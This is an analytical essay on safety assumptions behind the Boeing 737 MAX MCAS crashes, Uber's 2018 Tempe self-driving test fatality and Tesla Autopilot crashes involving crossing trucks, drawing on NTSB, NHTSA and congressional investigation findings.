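MCAS reacted to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the software's safety assessment after the crashes. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the stabiliser when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up and the measured angle passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse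 the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make it push the nose down in normal flight, and again after every correction. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the aircraft. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes MCAS as part of an existing single-channel system for trimming the aircraft. Boeing had not added a comparison between the sensors or a limit on the software's authority that would have contained such a fault.

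Boeing increased MCAS's authority over the stabiliser during development. It first designed the system for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft's handling near a stall was also unacceptable at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. Air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. MCAS moved it at 0.27 degrees a second. The first unwanted movements on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds, or about two and a half degrees each.

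Boeing did not revise its written safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. Pilots tried the revised version in a motion simulator in 2016, and the severity rating stayed the same. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version after the extension, so the formal assessment covered only an earlier version that was weaker than the one Boeing sold.

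### How Boeing rated the danger

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation, up to the software's full authority, as "major" in normal flight. The rating meant such an activation could reduce the pilots' control, reduce redundancy or increase the crew's workload, and that its probability had to be "remote".

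The Joint Authorities Technical Review also mentions an MCAS failure condition with the next higher rating, "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet this figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. With that factor, a system failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is rare enough:

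10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The reviewers objected that the factor came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it to demonstrate reliability was not standard practice.

The "major" rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing's engineers assumed a pilot would need one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond. In four seconds the stabiliser would move 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees, which they thought a pilot could easily overcome. If nobody intervened, however, a movement like those on the accident flights would be more than twice as large.

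Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it had tested the response to the movement regardless of its cause. It therefore did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off stall, airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing had recorded the unwanted movement as acceptable, but the NTSB found no sign in the written assessment that anyone had considered how a crew would perceive the movement with several other alarms going off.

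A second analysis could have filled this gap. Boeing had studied failures of the angle-of-attack sensors, but only in the worst combination, with one sensor lost and the other giving false readings. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Judging a hazard by its worst case is sound practice, but Boeing did not examine the failure of a single sensor, which looked milder but was enough to activate MCAS.

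### The ten-second result

Boeing had evidence against its assumption as early as 2012, before it extended MCAS to low speeds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result "catastrophic". According to an internal Boeing document, this was because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Fortune (2020) quotes an email of 1 November 2012 in which one employee tells another that "the reaction time was long".

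One slow response in a simulator does not show how often airline pilots would be slow. It does show that the severity of the failure depended on a few seconds of human reaction time. If some crews take too long, the probability of a crash is

P(crash) = P(unintended activation) × P(crew too slow)

The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 in a billion. If one crew in 100 is too slow, the probability of unintended activation must be no more than 1 in 10 million, which is the limit for a "hazardous" failure. Boeing's "major" rating makes sense only if practically every crew reacts in time.

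According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never told the FAA, its airline customers or their pilots about the ten-second finding. But the committee's hearing record, *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), shows that Boeing had not lost track of it. The record lists a slide on the finding that was based on a Boeing document from June 2018, four months before the first crash. ASIS International reports that the committee's staff saw the case as a strong argument for a disclosure requirement.

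In 2015, Boeing employees also questioned the design's reliance on one sensor, and in 2016 they asked about false sensor readings and whether a pilot could cope with repeated activation. The committee's staff found that Boeing had not investigated these concerns thoroughly enough, and that colleagues had dismissed some of them. Nobody passed the concerns on to the FAA, and no rule specifically required anyone to.

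Boeing also considered repeated unintended activations and set that scenario aside. It decided that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's trim after each. That reasoning relied on the same pilots reacting correctly every time.

### Three flights

The first crew to face the fault landed safely. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. After correcting it several times, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut off the electric trim with two switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

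A different crew flew the same aircraft next, on 29 October, with the same sensor error. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the pilots corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS started again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered these movements but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

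On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX showed 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees more than the right one. The crew did use the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The switches disable both MCAS and the pilots' electric trim, so the pilots have to trim by turning a wheel by hand. The wheel gets harder to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

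Boeing told the NTSB about four assumptions it had made about pilots. They compare poorly with the two accident flights.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the problem and can counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure | The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the control column to fly level |
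| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force | The Ethiopian captain countered only part of the first movement; the Lion Air crew did not fully counter the last few |
| Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised | Neither crew carried out the relevant procedure at the first movement |

The pilots' manual also did not describe MCAS. An early draft had described it, but Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove the description. The FAA agreed on 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers at Boeing had approved the redesign of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that no formal process had required all the disciplines involved to agree to the removal. The relevant emergency procedure covered any runaway stabiliser, so a crew could in principle stop MCAS without knowing about it. But knowing about MCAS would have given them a reason to connect a stall warning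 with a stabiliser that kept moving.

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, and that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions in its report. The crews' reactions show that the assumptions failed on these flights, but not how many other crews would have coped.

In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered additions to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. At a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing in December 2019, the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, described an FAA analysis from the weeks after that order. The FAA had estimated that the unchanged design could cause up to 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 out of 100 crews reacted correctly within ten seconds. It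 nevertheless let the aircraft fly for a limited period while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash happened during that period. The FAA had accepted the risk a second time and had again relied on the crew's reaction.

### Whether Boeing could have prevented the crashes

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

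The comparison alone would probably have prevented both crashes, because the two sensors' readings differed by about 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other. Two sensors are not enough to show which one is wrong, but MCAS only has to detect that one is wrong and switch itself off. Switching off would have been the safer failure by Boeing's own ratings, which classed the loss of MCAS as minor and its unintended activation as major. The comparison also needed no new sensor, because the aircraft already had two.

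Limiting MCAS to one activation would have helped the Lion Air crew, who countered the first movement but were worn down by the repeated activations. It might have helped the Ethiopian crew less, because their captain countered only part of the first movement. A limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer would have helped them more, because they could then have held the nose up despite the part left uncorrected.

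Engineers already knew enough before the crashes to take all of these measures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA and European guidance already described suitable fail-safe techniques. It also found that Boeing internally instructed designers to eliminate a hazard, or protect against it through design features or warnings, before relying on pilots. Leveson's scale of control strength leads to the same order. The reviewers believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

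The effort needed to add a comparison between sensors is harder to judge. Boeing would have had to change software in an older system, then test and certify the change. Boeing also wanted to present MCAS as an extension of that older system. In a June 2013 email, an employee warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". A visible redesign could have had the same effect. Even so, comparing two existing signals was a modest change for an airliner programme, and Boeing made it after the first crash had shown the need.

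### The defence of accepted practice

Boeing responds that it used the same assumptions for MCAS as for flight controls on all its models, and the NTSB confirmed that they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The guidance explicitly stated that a pilot would act immediately to reduce unusual control forces. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. Boeing also denies hiding MCAS and says its employees repeatedly described it to regulators and customers, by name, as a new system.

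The record supports part of this defence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied to a modified aircraft. Its chair wrote that the standards on pilot reaction had served the industry well for decades. The Lion Air crew that landed safely also showed that pilots could control the fault, although that crew did not recognise it at the first movement either.

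But the reviewers could not find any studies that supported the four seconds. The three-second reaction time went back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. NASA had since tested active airline pilots and found that they took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong. Tests with pilots who know which fault is coming are poor evidence of how a crew will respond on a routine flight. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded that the available methods for assessing human error in safety assessments were not very satisfactory.

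Accepted practice also did not require Boeing to consider only a four-second response. The FAA let manufacturers assume correct pilot responses partly on the condition that they designed controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to the warnings a faulty sensor would trigger, and it knew from its own simulator that a slow response could be catastrophic. The defence therefore explains why the assumption passed certification, but it is a much weaker justification for keeping the assumption for MCAS.

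According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing recorded its assumptions in internal coordination sheets, separate from its database of design requirements, and there was no obvious procedure for checking that they remained valid. Engineers could therefore give MCAS more authority without being prompted to check whether pilots would still react in time.

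## Uber's 2018 test crash and the safety operator

When Uber tested automated cars on public roads, it relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes, just as Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a fault within four seconds. Uber expected mistakes because the software was unfinished. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test vehicles, a modified Volvo XC90 driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

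### The last six seconds

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an object of unknown type as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road, but because the software kept changing her class, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or move along the lane next to the car's.

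| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
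| 1.5 | Unknown | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software gave no signal that it was waiting. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. In this crash it no longer could, so the software sounded the alert instead, far too late for anyone to react.

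Besides delaying braking, the software limited how quickly it could increase, to 5 m/s³. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact but kept to this limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

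Recognising Herzberg earlier would have helped much more. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and prevent the crash. Uber's operator had a simpler task than Boeing's pilots, who had faced a confusing set of alarms. The operator probably had enough time, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

### What Uber overlooked and what it decided

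The software's designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it recognised someone as a pedestrian and kept tracking them as one. The NTSB does not mention the designers considering this case and dismissing it, so nobody seems to have considered it when designing the software.

Other people at Uber knew about jaywalkers, however. The company's training course for operators used motorised dummies to prepare them for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them while the car was driving itself. Anyone who compared the course with the software's assumptions about pedestrians could have found the mismatch. The situation is not unusual either, as Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, pointed out that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly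 75 per cent in the dark.

Uber could not have marked the scenario "not applicable" either, because the crash happened within its operational design domain, which allowed testing on urban roads at up to 45 mph and at any time of day. Uber's software enforced only part of that domain. The automation would not engage away from a mapped route, but operators were responsible for not testing in heavy rain or snow.

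Uber did make three deliberate decisions that left more to the operator.

| Decision | Uber's reason | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back emergency braking for one second | False alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres | Uber removed the delay |
| Switch off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while the car drove itself | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands | Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out priorities with Volvo |
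| Use one operator instead of two | A new tablet simplified note-taking, and Uber could run more vehicles | Uber returned to two operators |

Each reason is understandable, and the NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system that still produces false alarms. But the delay gave the operator a bigger role in emergencies, and switching off Volvo's system removed a backup in case the operator failed. Then, about five months before the crash, Uber removed the second person. The NTSB describes no assessment of how these design and operating decisions would work together. They implied accepting a risk, but nobody seems to have recorded that risk as a loss scenario with a disposition.

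Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The system was also designed to protect pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when it first detected her. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, recreated the situation on a closed course using the same car model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

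The Volvo system is therefore the clearest example of a safeguard that Uber could have had. Solving the radar problem took engineering work, but Uber had done it by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash. A second operator would have required no new technology, and other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019).

### What the operator contributes

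An invented calculation shows how much can depend on the operator. Suppose that an automated test vehicle gets into a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours and that the operator misses one in 50 of these situations. If every missed situation ends in a crash, the crash rate is

1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000 per vehicle-hour

A fleet that drives 1,000 hours a day would then crash about once every 50 days, compared with about once a day without operators. The other rows of the table change one or two of the figures.

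| Case | Dangerous situations | Share missed | Fleet hours a day | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 50 | 1,000 | 50 days |
| No operators | 1 per 1,000 hours | All | 1,000 | 1 day |
| Small trial | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 50 | 20 | 2,500 days |
| Distracted operators | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 5 days |
| Better software | 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 in 50 | 1,000 | 500 days |
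| Better software, distracted operators | 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 50 days |

A risk that looks acceptable in a small trial, with almost seven years between crashes, can become unacceptable when the developer adds vehicles, even if the software and the operators stay the same. In the bottom row, the software has become ten times better, but the fleet crashes as often as it did at the start because the operators pay less attention.

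People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so a developer who relaxes supervision because the software has improved could easily cancel out the improvement. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) concludes that a safety case for road testing has to account for both the failures that developers expect and how effectively supervisors deal with them in practice.

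The same arithmetic applies to the size of the crew. Suppose that a fleet drives 500 hours a day with two people in each car, and that the second person catches half of the situations the first one misses. The crew then misses one in 100 situations, and the fleet crashes about every 200 days. If the developer splits the crews and puts twice as many cars on the road, the fleet drives 1,000 hours a day, the operators miss one in 50, and the fleet crashes about every 50 days. The developer has four times as many crashes with the same number of people. These figures don't estimate Uber's actual risk, but Uber did give the larger number of vehicles as a reason for moving to one operator.

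In the invented shuttle record, the acceptance of the cyclist scenario expired at the first run without an operator. The calculation suggests that someone should also have reviewed it at other times, such as when more shuttles arrived or a software update made interventions rare. A note that says only "acceptable during development" would stay in force through these changes.

### Complacency and the missing safety plan

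The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous loop, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Many of her glances were short, so she would not have missed a third of all hazards, but it would have been very optimistic to assume that she would miss only one in 50.

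The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully than they should, often because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. The NTSB had also found that drivers relied too much on automation in earlier car crashes. Uber therefore had good reason to expect complacency despite its rules, which required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, and banned phones. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' job would be.

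Uber also had evidence from its own cars that the phone rule alone was not keeping operators attentive. It had installed cameras facing the operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 who had broken the rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was. The NTSB's investigators found no sign that Uber had ever checked the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. Regular checks would have been a cheap safeguard, since the cameras were already in the cars.

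Uber's test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations, who ran the tests, was also responsible for assessing their risks but had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car, so no outside official had to ask Uber how it would keep that person attentive.

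### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. A car braking from 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph, so the lower speed limit alone made the tests much safer.

The new software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. It also braked in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the impact. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact, which prevented the crash. Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers already knew the crash in detail, so the result is better evidence that they had fixed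 this fault than that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the one-second delay, which suggests the delay was unnecessary for the new software at 25 mph. This does not show that Uber could have safely removed it from the old software at 45 mph, where needless hard braking could have caused other crashes.

Uber put the second operator back and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Operators spent at most four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. Uber set up a separate safety department, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. The NTSB judged that the new supervision and Uber's plan for a safety management system only began to address the problems, and Uber expected to need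 until 2024 to introduce that system fully.

### Whether road tests must tolerate gaps

Uber's software was unfinished, and developers test unfinished software partly to find its defects. *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* argues that defects are to be expected in a test vehicle, so the failure to recognise Herzberg was not the main lesson of the crash. It adds that a ban on imperfect systems "basically outlaws road testing at this stage". *Safety Drivers for Robocars* concedes that such tests put the public at risk, but asks how much risk is tolerable and points out that society also lets teenage beginners drive, at first with an adult beside them.

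This is a fair defence of the software's failure to recognise Herzberg, because developers could hardly test on public roads if they had to fix every such gap first. But the defence works only if the operator is a reliable safeguard, which makes a lapse in supervision more serious. The comparison with teenagers also has a weakness, because a beginner's frequent mistakes tend to keep the adult alert, whereas a car that completes the same route dozens of times without trouble makes it easy for its operator to relax.

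MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, goes further, arguing that people make poor safety drivers and that systems relying on them might be more dangerous than fully automated ones. For the same vehicle and software, this seems too pessimistic, because even an operator who misses one hazard in five prevents four out of five crashes in the invented example. The warning is more convincing if developers leave out other safeguards because an operator is on board. Uber did something close to this when it designed its emergency braking to rely on the operator's intervention.

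Developers can therefore tolerate an unfinished function during a test if another safeguard covers it and they have evidence that the safeguard works. Formally accepting the remaining risk before a test would at least oblige someone to ask for that evidence.

### Making the operator part of the analysis

*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, a University of Warwick study, describes a way to produce such evidence. The team applied STPA to a level 4 prototype and treated the safety operator, whom it calls the safety driver, as one of the controllers. Like the software, the driver can give unsafe commands based on a wrong picture of the situation. The team looked for the causes of these mistakes and turned them into tests.

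In the team's main example, the car approaches a lower speed limit with the automation switched off, and the driver does not brake. The analysis works backwards from this unsafe control action:

1. The driver believes that the automation is on and will slow the car down.
2. The driver believes this because the display shows that the automation is on.
3. The display is wrong.

Engineers then reverse the test by making the display show that the automation is on when it is off. The car approaches a 30 mph sign at 50 mph, and the engineers observe whether the driver is misled. They keep other traffic from following closely, since a driver might hesitate to brake for fear of being hit from behind. The driver passes the test by neither believing the display nor expecting the automation to brake.

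The team produced 635 test scenarios in this way, including 276 for the brake pedal and 124 for the steering wheel, which is far more detailed than an entry saying "the operator will intervene". But the study does not report how the drivers performed, so it shows that analysts can include the operator, but not how much safer the tests became. Its pass criteria are also hard to apply, because engineers can see whether a driver brakes but not what the driver believes. A driver who fails the display test by trusting the display has not acted unreasonably, so the better response may be to fix the display or add an independent warning.

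The main example involves an attentive but misinformed driver, which was not the problem in Tempe, but the same steps could produce a test for Uber's situation. The unsafe control action would be that the operator does not brake for a crossing pedestrian while the software is holding back the brakes. After dozens of trips without trouble, and with no alert, the operator might believe that the road is clear or that the car will brake by itself. Just writing this down would have suggested a possible remedy, sounding the alert as soon as the software starts holding back the brakes.

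Engineers could test the operator by sending a dummy across a closed course while the software does not brake. Uber's training already included dummies, but trainees learning about hazards expect something to happen. To show how an operator behaves on the seventy-fourth trip, the test would have to come without warning, late in a long, uneventful drive.

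## Tesla Autopilot outside its operating domain

Tesla left its customers to supervise Autopilot, a job similar to the one Uber paid and trained people to do for its unfinished software. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, which makes it a level 2 system on the SAE scale. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering function, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them use it on any road with adequate lane markings. One driver died in Florida in 2016 and another in 2019 when trucks crossed in front of their cars.

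### The manual and the software

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The NTSB's report on the first of the two crashes, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), distinguishes hard constraints, which the software imposed, from soft constraints, which were only instructions to the driver.

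| Subject | Instruction in the manual | What the software did in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads | Allowed Autosteer wherever it detected lane markings |
| City streets | Do not use the cruise control where there are cyclists and pedestrians | Capped the cruising speed at 45 mph if it could not detect the speed limit |
| Hands | Keep them on the wheel at all times | Above 45 mph, gave a first warning after one to five minutes without hands |

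Traffic enters and leaves a limited-access road only by ramps, so none crosses it. Autopilot would not start if the driver's seat belt was unfastened, but it would start on a road with many junctions.

The software used satellite positioning, commercial map data and the camera's reading of speed signs to classify roads as "preferred" or "non-preferred". On non-preferred roads, it limited the car to 5 mph over the speed limit, while on preferred roads the driver could set a speed of up to 90 mph. The classification seems to have depended on whether the road had a central divider, which separates oncoming traffic but does not stop a truck from crossing at a junction.

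Crossing traffic was therefore outside the domain only in the weakest of the senses described earlier. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to handle it, but nothing prevented Autopilot from operating where it occurred.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston on US-27A, a divided highway with side roads. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

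Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a truck crossing the car's path, and Autopilot did not recognise this one. The car's separate automatic emergency braking did not activate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, tested the same model and a comparable Mercedes on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's collision avoidance systems had no design defect. They had worked as designed, but the crash happened on a type of road that Autopilot was not intended for.

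The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and in that time it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times and followed six of those warnings with a chime. He always touched the wheel before the second, louder chime. His last input was to raise the cruising speed, almost two minutes and more than two miles before the crash. According to the NTSB, he and the truck driver could have seen each other in time to prevent the crash.

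The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by permitting both long periods of inattention and use that went against the manual. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers limit their level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those limits.

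In September 2016, Tesla shortened the time before the first warning and made Autosteer unavailable after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. However, on a preferred road with no vehicle ahead, a driver going faster than 45 mph could still take both hands off the wheel for two minutes before the first warning. A United Nations regulation adopted at about that time required a warning after 15 seconds. Drivers could still use Autosteer on any road with adequate markings.

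### Delray Beach, 2019

The second crash happened on 1 March 2019 on US 441 in Delray Beach. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* counts 34 side roads and private driveways along five miles of this highway. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 hit the trailer at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone and lost its roof, as the Model S had.

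The driver had switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds and about 300 metres before the impact. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, so he received none. Even under the 15-second rule, it would have come too late. According to the NTSB, a driver watching the road would have seen the truck in time, but this driver neither braked nor steered.

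The NTSB again blamed overreliance on automation, although the evidence for it is weaker than in Williston, where the driver had kept his hands off the wheel for most of a long trip. Ten seconds of Autosteer can hardly make anyone complacent, so the overreliance would have to come from habit. The case against the design is stronger, because a rule that kept Autosteer off on roads with crossing traffic would have left the driver to steer for those ten seconds. He might still have looked away, but people rarely do so for long when they are steering.

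By then the manual listed the conditions for using Autopilot more explicitly, including the absence of cross traffic, but the software still did not restrict Autopilot by type of road. This time the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system to its intended conditions as a contributing factor, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits.

### "Not applicable"

Five of the six manufacturers responded about the recommended limits, and the NTSB considered their responses acceptable. Tesla did not officially respond, but it stated its position while the NTSB was investigating another fatal Autopilot crash, in Mountain View, California, in 2018. According to the NTSB, Tesla said that under the SAE standard, "operational design domain limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla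 added that Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

Tesla had some support for treating level 2 differently. NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles directed its guidance on operating domains mainly at levels 3 to 5, where the system does not rely on a human driver in the same way. But according to the NTSB, the SAE standard discusses the need for manufacturers to define the conditions in which driver-assistance features are designed to operate, and Tesla had published such conditions in its own manual. The NTSB argued that operating limits matter just as much at level 2, because these systems can handle fewer situations.

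Tesla's statement applies the phrase "not applicable" to the operating-domain limits themselves rather than to one loss scenario. The effect is much the same, because a manufacturer that leaves the choice of road to the driver no longer has to keep the system away from crossing trucks. Tesla had considered crossing traffic and warned drivers about it, whereas the designers of Uber's software apparently had not thought of jaywalkers. Tesla's decision to leave Autopilot available on roads with crossing traffic implied setting the scenario aside. The reply to the NTSB is the closest thing in the public evidence to a written disposition, and it assumes that the driver remains attentive. The Williston crash had already given Tesla a reason to re-examine that assumption.

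NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop a method of verifying operating-domain limits, but would act if it found a trend of safety defects. This policy avoids imposing rules on a new technology before anyone knows how it performs. The drawback is that NHTSA can't identify a trend until enough crashes have happened, which in this case took years.

### The 2021 investigation and the recall

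NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021 and extended it in June 2022 under the number EA22-002. The closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 of them for reasons such as too little data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number |
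|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to react | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road, for example a wet one | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

In 78 crashes the driver had at least five seconds to react, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention and used it appropriately, while the ease and extent of its control gave them confidence. The agency called the difference between what drivers expected and what the system could do a "critical safety gap". Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

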